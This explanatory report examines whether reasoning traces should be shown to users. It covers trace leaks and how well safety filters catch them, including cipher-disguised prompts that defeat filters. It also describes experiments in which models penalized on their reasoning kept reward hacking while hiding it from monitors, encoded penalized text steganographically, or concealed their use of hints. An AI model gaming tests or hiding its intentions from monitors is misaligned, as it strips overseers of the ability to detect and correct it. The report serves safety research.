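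Li, Hou and colleagues compared their judges with three people on 80 samples and found that the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This suggests the judges are reliable in ordinary cases. But the median model leaked on about one prompt in 400, so a random set of 80 would probably contain no leaks, and the check may be weak evidence of how well the judges identify them.

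Some labels describe a flaw in the reasoning, not dangerous content. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhang, Loye and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for risky patterns in DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful questions wrapped in jailbreaks. One pattern was "harmful additions", in which the model volunteers details such as the components of a poison. Another was "weak vacillation", in which it rejects the dangerous request but hesitates over something superficial, such as whether to play the character that the jailbreak demands. Only 6.6 percent of the responses had no risky pattern. The other 93.4 percent did not necessarily contain hazardous information, since Zhang, Loye and colleagues say that weak vacillation is not directly harmful.

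### How well filters work on traces

Anthropic's 2025 policy of showing the trace and encrypting its dangerous parts needed a filter that could recognize those parts. Li, Wang and colleagues tested existing filters on 800 answers and 800 traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Doubao Seed 1.6, which three safety experts labelled by majority vote. They measured how well the filters matched the experts' labels using the F1 score, which combines the proportion of flagged texts that are unsafe with the proportion of unsafe texts that are flagged. A perfect filter scores 100.

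The table gives each filter's F1 score on answers, then on traces, for the three models with published results.

| Filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 1 | 36.4, then 13.0 | 37.0, then 15.9 | 42.1, then 6.9 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 45.3, then 23.0 | 34.9, then 18.9 | 44.7, then 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9, then 21.4 | 65.3, then 52.7 | 67.3, then 53.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3, then 3.5 | 43.6, then 37.1 | 57.9, then 52.3 |

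The largest drop was 35.2 points, for Meta's LlamaGuard 1 filter on Grok 3. Two other versions of LlamaGuard also did worse on traces than on answers for every model, although one lost only 0.2 points on Gemini. The filters weren't very good at judging answers either. Their developers had trained them mostly on questions and answers, whereas a trace can run to thousands of tokens, often changes direction and may reach a safe conclusion after an unsafe passage. Li, Wang and colleagues found that these safe conclusions often misled the filters.

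Training and better instructions can fix much of this weakness. The researchers trained a small filter on 7,000 labelled traces, and it scored 91.8 on traces from open models and 81.4 on traces from commercial ones, compared with 56.2 and 33.7 for LlamaGuard 4. Replacing a standard filter prompt with the researchers' detailed instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 76.0 to 87.8 on open models' traces and from 65.6 to 80.2 on commercial ones. The comparison somewhat favors the researchers' own filter, because it counts "potentially harmful" traces, which hint at a method without usable detail, as unsafe. Filters built to a narrower definition lose points for letting those traces through.

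By August 2026, the best filters classified traces almost as well as answers. Wu and colleagues tested 18 filters and found average F1 scores of 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces. The best, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 86.1 on answers and 84.3 on traces. It missed 13.7 percent of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of safe ones.

Those error rates would cause more trouble in practice than you would expect from the F1 score, because few ordinary traces are unsafe. Suppose a company screens 10,000 traces, 100 of which are unsafe, and the filter makes errors at the same rates. It would catch about 86 unsafe traces and miss 14, but it would also flag about 1,560 safe ones, so users would lose about 18 safe traces for every unsafe one. A less sensitive setting would block fewer safe traces but release more unsafe ones.

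Attackers can also disguise their requests with a simple code, such as a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. When prompts were disguised this way, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's score on traces fell to 38.9, and two of the other filters scored zero.

Redaction is harder than flagging a whole trace, because the filter has to find the dangerous lines. Wu and colleagues measured the word overlap between the evidence in the filters' explanations and the passages that the labelling models had quoted. The best score on traces was 14.9 out of 100. Part of the shortfall may come from filters that paraphrased the evidence instead of quoting it, but a company still could not rely on these filters to choose which sentences to cut before publishing the rest. The *Reasoning Shield* filter did better on a related task. Reviewers checked its analyses of 120 risky traces and found that it had identified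 relevant evidence in 89.2 percent of them. That is accurate enough to help a person review a trace, but not to remove every dangerous sentence automatically.

### What a trace could add for an attacker

An unsafe trace followed by a refusal often starts with the model recognizing a problem with the request. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) reports that models can identify malicious intent when they first restate a request, yet still write harmful steps later. It suggests that safety training teaches them to refuse in the answer without changing their tendency to follow instructions while they reason. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) similarly reports that the models it tested usually recognized that a request was controversial but often went into detail anyway.

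Kakkar and colleagues give the most detailed account of what such traces contain. Their 1,018 traces came from four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The team split the traces into 56,931 sentences and labelled each by its role, using 16 categories. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set using some of those as examples.

About 39 percent of the sentences contained harmful technical knowledge, and another 14 percent broke the task into steps. An answer that complied with the request would probably contain both. Other sentences were more typical of working notes. In 4.3 percent, the model named an obstacle and proposed a way around it, and in 2.8 percent it checked whether its own harmful claims were accurate. Another 3.5 percent were about avoiding detection. An average trace had between two and three sentences about workarounds and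 one or two checks.

Those few sentences could be disproportionately useful to an attacker. Someone who doesn't know what to do when a step goes wrong will often fail even with instructions. An answer tends to give only the method the model chose, while a trace may also give the methods it rejected and why. In the car-theft example, the answer might name one vulnerable car, while the trace explains why relaying the fob's signal would not work on three others, so a thief who read it would avoid three failed attempts.

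Nobody tested the methods that a model rejects in its trace; the model predicted that they would fail, and it may be wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how these models work, cites evidence that when a model reflects on its work, it mostly confirms what it already thought and rarely changes its final output. The review also cites studies in which longer reasoning did not reliably improve factual accuracy. A sentence such as "wait, let me check that quantity" may therefore reassure a reader without making the quantity any more likely to be right.

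Traces are also disorganized. A model may propose a step, replace it and return to the original several paragraphs later. An expert could pick out the useful parts but probably needs them least, while a beginner might combine a correct quantity from one attempt with a procedure from another. When any mistake would make a task fail, a long trace with errors could be less useful than a short answer, or even delay an attacker.

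*HarmThoughts* does not show which effect is stronger. Kakkar and colleagues labelled the traces but not the answers, so it is unclear from their data how many of the workarounds also appeared in the answers. They report seven requests for which two models received different harm ratings. In two of these, the model with the better rating had a larger proportion of harmful sentences in its trace. Neither case is a leak, because the better rating was "partly harmful" rather than "safe".

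### From a "harmful" label to uplift

A trace can be labelled unsafe without giving an attacker much help, as the clearest leak that Zhou and colleagues print shows. Someone asks R1 how to infiltrate the networks of the United Nations. R1's trace covers phishing emails, going through a supplier that has access, and the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached American government agencies through a software company. R1 then refuses. The trace contains information that would help, so it is unsafe by the researchers' definition. But newspapers around the world reported the SolarWinds attack, and anyone able to carry out something like it already knows that suppliers are a way in, so reading the trace would add almost nothing to what they could do.

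A poison recipe with correct quantities could receive the same label. The benchmarks mostly don't separate the two, although *Reasoning Shield* partly does, since the highest of its three levels, "harmful", is reserved for traces with actionable details. Its levels still don't account for what an attacker could find elsewhere.

*FlagEval Findings Report* scored the harmfulness of responses with a rubric that rewards them for being specific and convincing and gives refusals no credit. Reasoning before answering had a mixed effect on most models' scores and clearly lowered them only for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhou and colleagues compared R1 and R1-70b with similar models that don't reason first, using questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. The reasoning models' responses were more helpful to the malicious request. In simulated phishing conversations, R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for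 manipulation skill, compared with 2.17 for DeepSeek-V3.

These results suggest that a model that reasons well can do more harm when it complies. They concern what the model tells or does to other people, and don't separate out what someone would gain from reading the trace. They also make it harder to infer the hazard from leak rates. The models that leak most are small and more likely to get the chemistry or the code wrong. A stronger model may leak on one prompt in a thousand, but the material it leaks is more likely to work. A low rate is therefore less reassuring for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra than for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the small models' high rates are a poor guide to how often the large ones leak.

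A trial with people is the direct way to measure uplift. Anthropic's weapons-related test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was such a trial, but it measured the effect of the model as a whole, so we can't tell how much of the small improvement came from reading traces. OpenAI's distillation experiment tested exact traces and summaries separately, but it trained other models on traces in bulk, whereas an attacker would be one person reading a few.

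To isolate the trace's effect, researchers would have to start with requests that the model refuses in its answer. One group of volunteers would get the refusal and internet access, and a second group would also get the raw trace. The difference between their success rates would be the trace's uplift. A third group, given a summary instead of the raw trace, could show how much of that uplift a summary preserves. In cybersecurity the volunteers could attack a closed test network, and in biology they could work on a harmless task that needs similar skills. The strongest models are the most worth testing, and only their developers can supply the raw traces.

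## Why not train models to keep hazardous content out of their reasoning?

A company that wants to publish its model's reasoning could train the model not to write dangerous things in it. It would lower the model's reward whenever a trace contained, for example, a recipe for poison, so that it wouldn't need to filter the recipe out later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all said they try to avoid this kind of training. They worry that penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning will change the text but not the behavior, and that they will then learn little from monitoring the traces.

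### From showing traces to training them

OpenAI's argument for hiding traces from users rests on the same worry. It predicts that a company that showed traces would be pushed into training its models to make them look acceptable. A model trained this way may learn to leave its plans out of the trace and carry them out anyway, so monitors that rely on the trace would miss misbehavior they would otherwise have caught. There is good experimental evidence that models can learn to do this, but the prediction about companies is harder to test.

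Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) took the prediction seriously in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations. The paper discusses making traces visible so that users can report problems, but warns that this could backfire because a company might train the reasoning to "look safe" and to avoid ordinary legal and reputational trouble. It does not recommend either showing or hiding traces.

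Showing traces can also affect training unintentionally. Developers often ask people to rate a model's responses, then train a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions as a reward. If the raters can see the trace, an ugly one may lead them to give a good answer a lower rating. Korbak and colleagues point out that this preference can influence the model even if the software that computes the reward never receives a trace.

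Traces are candid largely because developers reward reasoning models for correct results and mostly ignore the reasoning that led to them. Training therefore reinforces whatever text helps the model reach a rewarded answer, including text that would lower the reward if it appeared in the answer. OpenAI compares the trace to a private space where the model can think without being punished for its thoughts.

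Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might reveal misbehavior. On a hard enough task, the model has to write out some of its reasoning because it needs the trace as working memory to complete so many steps in sequence. On an easier task, it doesn't need the trace but tends to write out its reasoning anyway. Training pressure probably threatens this tendency more, since the model can stop writing out its reasoning and still do the task.

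### Penalizing "bad thoughts"

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on this, which Bowen Baker and colleagues ran at the company. They gave a reasoning model partly written software and told it to make the code pass all its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. The model could earn its reward by writing working code or by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. During training it found two tricks that worked in nearly all the tasks. One ended the program early with a signal that it had succeeded, and the other made the testing software skip the test. The team had to fix the tasks by hand each time.

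The researchers then used GPT-4o, an older model, as a monitor. They gave one version only the model's actions, such as its edits and commands, and gave the other the trace as well. The monitor with the trace caught about 95 percent of the cheating, and the one without it caught about 60 percent. The trace helped because it often contained the model's plans. A reviewer who might otherwise have to search thousands of lines of code for a deliberate flaw could learn of it from one sentence in the trace.

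Next, the team lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged signs of cheating in its trace. The penalized model cheated less than a similar model trained without the penalty, and it completed more tasks honestly. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

Two of the traces show the difference. Without the penalty, a model wrote that it could skip all the tests, then worked out the code to do so and added it. With the penalty, a model wrote "Nothing problematic here", went through several possible causes of the fault, and then replaced the failing check with an instruction that does nothing.

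A person who looked at that last edit could have spotted the cheating. The monitor read only the trace in this part of the experiment, because the team wanted to isolate the effect of supervising traces. The result therefore shows that the trace lost its value as evidence, but not that the cheating could not be detected by other means.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quotes the team's finding that a small amount of this training was purely beneficial, making the model more capable with no increase in cheating. The concealment came later in training, and a company might hope to stop before then. But it would have trouble finding that point, because the monitor usually reports less cheating whether the model has started hiding it or has really improved. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on traces, and to treat even light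 pressure with "extreme caution".

### Accidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google has since seen a similar effect. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, it mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

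Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent. For every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number taken silently would rise from about 11 to about 46. The number the model mentioned would fall only slightly, from 89 to 80. Cheating terms fell much more, so the model may also have written less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Anyone who judged the training by the words in the traces would have thought it succeeded.

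The penalty is a likely cause, because in a similar run at Google where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning traces of models it released to the training signal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. ("CoT" means chain of thought.) Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same problem. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, counted this as at least the second independent incident at Anthropic and was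 more worried about the company's procedures than about these particular models.

OpenAI made a similar mistake. Some of the models it used to grade training attempts could read the traces of the models they were grading. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected about 1.5 percent of attempts. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training. It concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability and asked Redwood to comment on a draft of its findings.

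Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the traces, and the models' results on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

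The remaining concern is that training might suppress rare remarks while barely changing a model's score on a general test of monitorability. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only for those. That would be about 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake), but the model might still learn never to mention the wish. The reviewer saw perhaps a 3 percent chance that the training had suppressed remarks about power-seeking or something similarly worrying.

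Such a small share of attempts would not matter much in a small experiment, but the largest companies do so much training that it could amount to more attempts than the total in most published research on how traces degrade. OpenAI ran its own experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models, and the trace properties it measured didn't change substantially. Redwood objects that these were not the properties it was most worried about. A model may learn to sound more confident in its traces faster or slower than it learns to stop mentioning its goals.

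If a model did stop mentioning such goals, a monitor might still catch it planning a harmful action. The company would mainly lose an early warning that something was wrong with the model.

### Would hiding traces prevent this?

OpenAI and Anthropic were already withholding raw traces from customers when they released the models affected by these accidents. The mistakes happened inside the companies' own training systems, where a grader can still read a trace that is hidden from the public. Nobody has suggested that customers' complaints caused the mistakes.

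A company can also show a trace without training it, as happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss. Baker and colleagues suggested that a company wanting to show users acceptable reasoning could have a separate model summarize or clean it. Mowshowitz proposed two other designs. In one, the model starts with a short hidden check of whether the request is safe to reason about in public. In the other, a second model reads the finished trace and passes it on in full if it is safe. If it isn't, the second model gives the user whatever information it can.

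Mowshowitz's second design suits today's filters because it doesn't require them to find the dangerous sentences within a trace. It would withhold many harmless traces by mistake, but users would still see more of the reasoning than they do now.

However, companies that show reasoning traces face pressure to tidy them up. Mowshowitz considers users' wish to see the reasoning the biggest incentive to train it, ahead of companies' wish to report good behavior or save money with shorter traces. A company could resist by keeping traces away from the people and software that score its models, and by not training on feedback from customers who have read them. It is hard to say whether it would keep to those rules if users kept sharing embarrassing screenshots.

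Training on answers can also change the trace. The same parameters produce both, so teaching a model to leave something out of its answers may teach it to leave the same thing out of its reasoning. Researchers tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The questions came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores. The models were told to ignore it but were rewarded for using it. In some runs, the researchers penalized only a summary that the model wrote after reasoning. The models still learned to use the leak without mentioning it in their traces, even on types of questions that were not in their training.

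In a medical example, one model pretended to be unsure about basic first aid for burns, then chose the essential oils that the user favored. These models were small and could cheat without writing anything down, so the effect may be weaker on harder tasks. It still matters for companies that show summaries, because if the reasoning model writes the summary itself and the company penalizes bad summaries, the penalties may also change what the model writes in its reasoning. A separate summarizer avoids this problem, provided the company doesn't use the summary to reward the reasoning model.

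A training method can make traces less candid even without judging what they contain. Developers sometimes add a "KL penalty", which discourages a model from writing too differently from how it wrote before training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their traces described an honest attempt at the task. The penalty may have favored text that looked like honest problem-solving because the models originally wrote that way.

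Some safety training shapes a model's reasoning on purpose. In deliberative alignment, for example, OpenAI teaches models to reason about its safety policies. Such training need not penalize a model for admitting a bad plan. But a reader of Redwood's review suggested that learning from example traces may also teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. If so, companies already put some pressure on traces, and a rule that banned only penalties would not remove it.

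Finally, a sufficiently smart deceptive model might hide its deception even without any pressure on its traces, as Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in response to the OpenAI experiment.

The monitoring argument therefore gives companies a strong reason to keep traces away from whatever scores the model during training. It gives them a weaker reason to hide traces from customers, because that helps only if showing them to customers would lead the company to let the scorer see them too.

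### Are hazardous facts different from bad intentions?

Most of these experiments penalized a model for revealing that it was cheating. A company worried about information hazards would instead want to penalize details such as the quantities in a recipe or the list of cars without immobilizers. The effect might differ because the model gains something different from writing those details.

OpenAI's experiment rewarded a model for cheating and penalized it for writing about cheating, so the model scored highest when it cheated without saying so. By contrast, a model often gains no reward from writing out hazardous facts. When a model describes ways to hide mace from airport security and then refuses to help, the description contributes little to the refusal. If a penalty taught the model to refuse sooner, it would lose no reward by omitting the description, so training would not favor disguising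 it.

The car-theft trace is a harder case because the model uses facts about theft to choose its advice. If the company penalized those facts, the reward for good advice would favor a trace that still contained them in a form the grader did not recognize.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes a similar case. The researchers penalized particular strings that a model was using to work through a task. The strings were neutral, so the model had no bad intention to conceal. It replaced them with other strings and kept solving the task the same way. When the penalized strings belonged to a larger class, the model also learned to encode members of the class that had not appeared in training.

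So a model may start disguising its reasoning without any bad intention, just because it needs the text and loses reward for writing it plainly. This would protect hazardous information poorly. For example, a penalty on names of cars might lead the model to invent labels for them. The labels would confuse the company's monitor as much as they would a thief, and a patient thief might still work out what they meant.

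This experiment does not settle whether penalizing hazardous facts would also make a model's reasoning reveal less about its intentions. The experiments with the Qwen models give some reason for concern, since concealment spread from one task to another, but all of those tasks involved cheating. A direct test would penalize a model only for hazardous facts, then give it coding tasks like OpenAI's and check whether its reasoning still revealed when it was about to cheat. The test should include both hazardous facts that the model needs for its answer and ones it doesn't, because the two kinds could give opposite results.

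Even if the model stayed candid about its intentions, removing hazardous facts from its reasoning would deprive the company of useful evidence. Its monitors look for dangerous users as well as misbehaving models, and a trace that works through the details of a weapon helps show what the request was really about. The facts also show what the model knows. If the model stopped writing them down before refusing, the company's testers might underestimate what a successful jailbreak could extract.

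For a closed model, a filter or summarizer can remove hazardous facts from the reasoning shown to users and leave the raw trace intact for monitoring. Training would be worth the risk only for facts that these tools miss. The case for training is stronger for an open-weight model, because its developer can't make anyone filter the traces. Even so, OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's reasoning traces directly.

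### Training that makes traces more informative

Some researchers have tried to make traces more revealing. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models that used hints slipped into questions admitted it in their reasoning. The researchers then trained Claude further on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct results but not the admissions themselves. They hoped that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also report it more faithfully. Faithfulness at first rose 63 percent from its starting level on one test and 41 percent on another, but it then leveled off and never exceeded 28 percent on the first test or 20 percent on the second.

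Another approach is to stop a model from learning to cheat without rewarding it for fooling the monitor. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT. When a monitor detects cheating during training, GRAFT directs what the model learns from that attempt into a separate set of parameters instead of lowering the reward. The researchers delete these parameters after training. Deleting them could prevent even types of cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task.

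GRAFT is promising because the model has less to gain from concealment when detection carries no penalty. But the researchers tested it only on small models with simple monitors, and they measured cheating, not whether traces stayed candid. They also didn't test it on hazardous facts, which would be harder to isolate when the model needs them for a harmless answer.

Korbak and colleagues write that supervising a model's reasoning directly might make it safer, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in the model's behavior. To judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, a developer has to measure monitorability before and after the training. Korbak and colleagues ask companies to publish these measurements in their system cards, along with the methods and their limitations.

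## What do users lose when they see only a summary?

A separate summarizer lets a company keep the raw trace candid and still give customers something to read. Many customers need nothing more, and people often find a summary easier to follow. Developers lose more, because they use the trace to find out why a model went wrong, and a summary can leave out the sentence that shows the cause. It is less clear whether the raw trace helps people judge if an answer is correct. The few studies of this are mostly small and rarely test the summaries companies provide.

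### What developers did with Gemini's traces

Google's switch from raw thoughts to summaries in May 2025 set off a long thread titled *Massive Regression* on its developer forum. The opening post, about Google's web tool for trying out its models, AI Studio, called the change "a fundamental downgrade in functionality" and drew 107 likes.

Several people had used the trace to catch misread instructions. A model often starts by breaking the request down, so a developer could spot a misunderstanding within a paragraph and correct the prompt. If the car-theft trace began with the assumption that the family parks on the street, the owner could add that the cars stay in a locked garage and ask again. An owner who saw only the unsuitable advice would have to guess what caused it. One user complained that this guessing led to repetitive loops, which used far more tokens than before.

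Others valued the trace for its bluntness. They described traces in which Gemini wrote that the user was wrong, then that it would stay polite and positive in the answer. They learned from the trace about a flaw in their work that the answer didn't mention, and they found that the summaries left out such remarks.

Debugging an agent is harder with only a summary, because a mistake early in a long task may not cause visible problems until many steps later. VentureBeat reported that one developer told Google the reasoning traces had "helped enormously" in tuning agents. A forum user said the raw text also shows whether thousands of tokens of earlier work are still useful or are just failed attempts, so the developer knows what to delete before the model continues.

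A trace can also reveal a bad action before it happens. O'Shei argues that this visibility often determines whether someone stops an agent in time or deals with the damage afterwards. For example, an agent told to delete old test data might wrongly conclude in its trace that the live database is a test copy. Anyone reading the trace as the agent worked could interrupt it. Someone reading a short progress note would probably see only that the agent was about to delete the test data, as the model believed, and would notice nothing wrong. Few people watch an agent this closely, but a customer could have software scan the raw trace for such mistakes.

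The thread is good evidence that developers relied on traces, but weak evidence of how much the traces improved their work, because the people who post in such a thread are the ones who miss the feature most.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model performed as before. He said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, but accepted that developers needed them and said that Google could explore bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio. He pointed out that the API had not previously returned any reasoning, so developers who used it were gaining summaries. In a later post in *Massive Regression*, a manager for the Gemini API called much of the criticism valid and asked developers to help Google find the right level of detail for the summaries.

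Kilpatrick's point about the app doesn't apply to developers who ask for the raw text. Yet a year and a half later, Google's API still offers them only summaries.

### How accurate are the summaries?

There is very little public evidence on what users lose when they see only a summary. OpenAI tested o1's summaries for forbidden content, but not for omissions or mistakes. Outsiders can seldom run their own test because they would need the raw trace to compare with the summary.

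*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the paper behind the privacy figures that Schneier reported, describes recovered hidden reasoning that was about five times as long as the summary users saw. A summary that short could still include every important step, since raw traces repeat themselves. But one summary covered only formatting, so its reader would have learned nothing about how the model solved the problem. A few examples like this aren't enough to show how often summaries mislead.

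One trace in the paper, from Claude Opus 4.8, suggests what a reader might miss. The model was asked how often a professor gets wet if he keeps some umbrellas at home and some at the office, and takes one only when it is raining. In the trace, the model starts with a formula from memory, then tries to verify it. The formula is wrong because it gives the share of trips on which he has no umbrella available, whether or not it rains. The visible answer opens as a derivation from first principles. A reader of the trace would know to check that derivation more carefully, in case the model had bent it to fit the remembered formula.

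Sometimes the summary is missing. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in freedom of expression cases. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's API returned an empty summary in half the cases. The share fell to 20 percent when the prompt set out the court's method step by step, and to 7 percent when the model first worked out a method from the court's guide.

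The model did reason, using about 1,700 tokens per case with the plain prompt and 3,550 with the guide, and the researchers paid for all of them. They did not grade the summaries because they judged that they could not reliably score a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest. A lawyer using the same model would have a written answer that argues for its conclusion, but often no account of how the model reached it.

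### Does seeing the reasoning improve people's judgment?

The most direct comparison comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The researchers showed high school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group different material with the answers.

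| What the group saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the raw trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted many more of the right ones. These results are more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion. It says that traces are persuasive but not informative, and that they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That criticism better fits the one-sided argument, since the people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

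The group shown the raw trace also did slightly better than the group shown the summary, but each group made only about 200 judgments, so the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may summarize differently.

One reason to show the raw text is that a confused, rambling trace may warn users that the answer is wrong, and a summarizer that tidies it up could remove the warning. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly.

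A larger experiment gives more reason for caution. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw no reasoning, a brief version or a longer one. Halfway through, the researchers began giving them a personality score for each candidate and told them that the AI did not have it. Participants then overruled the AI more often, as they should have, but those who saw its reasoning agreed with it more than those who did not. The agreement rate was 81.3 percent with the brief version and 81.7 percent with the longer one, compared with 77.3 percent with no reasoning.

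The extra information raised accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 in the brief group and 15.0 in the longer one. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that visible reasoning crowds out people's own knowledge. But part of the difference may arise because seeing the reasoning had made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea, which left them less room to improve in the second. The extra agreement is harder to dismiss. Both versions were cleaned-up rewrites of Gemini's reasoning, so the result is a warning about the kind of text companies show today. A raw trace, with its doubts and false starts, might not have the same effect.

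The layout of a model's reasoning also affects how well people find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in short pieces of reasoning and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 percent of sound examples. When the model stated a plan before carrying it out, they identified the faulty step only 57.1 percent of the time and wrongly reported an error in 19.2 percent of sound examples. Even so, slightly more people preferred the version with a plan.

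The reasoning in that study averaged fewer than four steps, so it was closer in length to a summary than to a hidden trace of several thousand tokens. The result suggests that users can check a model's work well from a summary if it keeps the actual steps in order, as Anthropic's greatest common divisor example does. A summary that reports only the plan would hide the error.

Full traces are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), people rated how well they understood the model's reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for raw DeepSeek-R1 traces and 4.55 for summaries. They rated their frustration at 4.58 for the traces and 2.04 for the summaries. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also described long traces as repetitive and poorly structured, and struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the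 model corrected itself. Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of two of these user studies, told VentureBeat that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem.

Better software could make raw traces easier to understand. *ReTrace* (2025) tested two visual layouts that gave readers an overview of a raw trace's structure. People understood the reasoning better with the layouts, but they were no better at checking the answers. They judged 17 of 18 correctly with the plain trace and 16 or 17 with the layouts, though the questions were easy.

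These studies give a company little reason to show long raw traces to everyone by default. But none of them tested experienced developers debugging their own systems, which is the use Google's customers complained about losing.

### What the raw trace itself leaves out

Even a complete trace may omit information that determined the model's answer. Anthropic measured this in April 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared a model's answers with and without a hint to establish that it had used the hint, then looked for any mention of the hint in the trace. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. Others were messages that the model had obtained the correct answer through unauthorized access to a system.

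When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, averaged over all types of hint. DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

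In a further test, the researchers rewarded models for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings they admitted it in under 2 percent of traces. They often invented a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, a model is given a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, along with a hint that points to fish, and it argues at length in its trace that fish is correct. A user who read that trace to check the answer would be worse off than one who looked up the question.

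Newer measurements are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models and found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the cases where it had influenced them. Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its result in Anthropic's study.

Much of that difference may come from the choice of questions, hints and judges. Scoring the same traces a second way raised the average to 82.6 percent, and one small model's score from 56.9 to 80.2 percent. Because the results depend so much on the method, the newer figures can't establish that traces have become more faithful since 2025. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on realistic prompts without artificial hints, so the hints are not the only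 cause of the problem.

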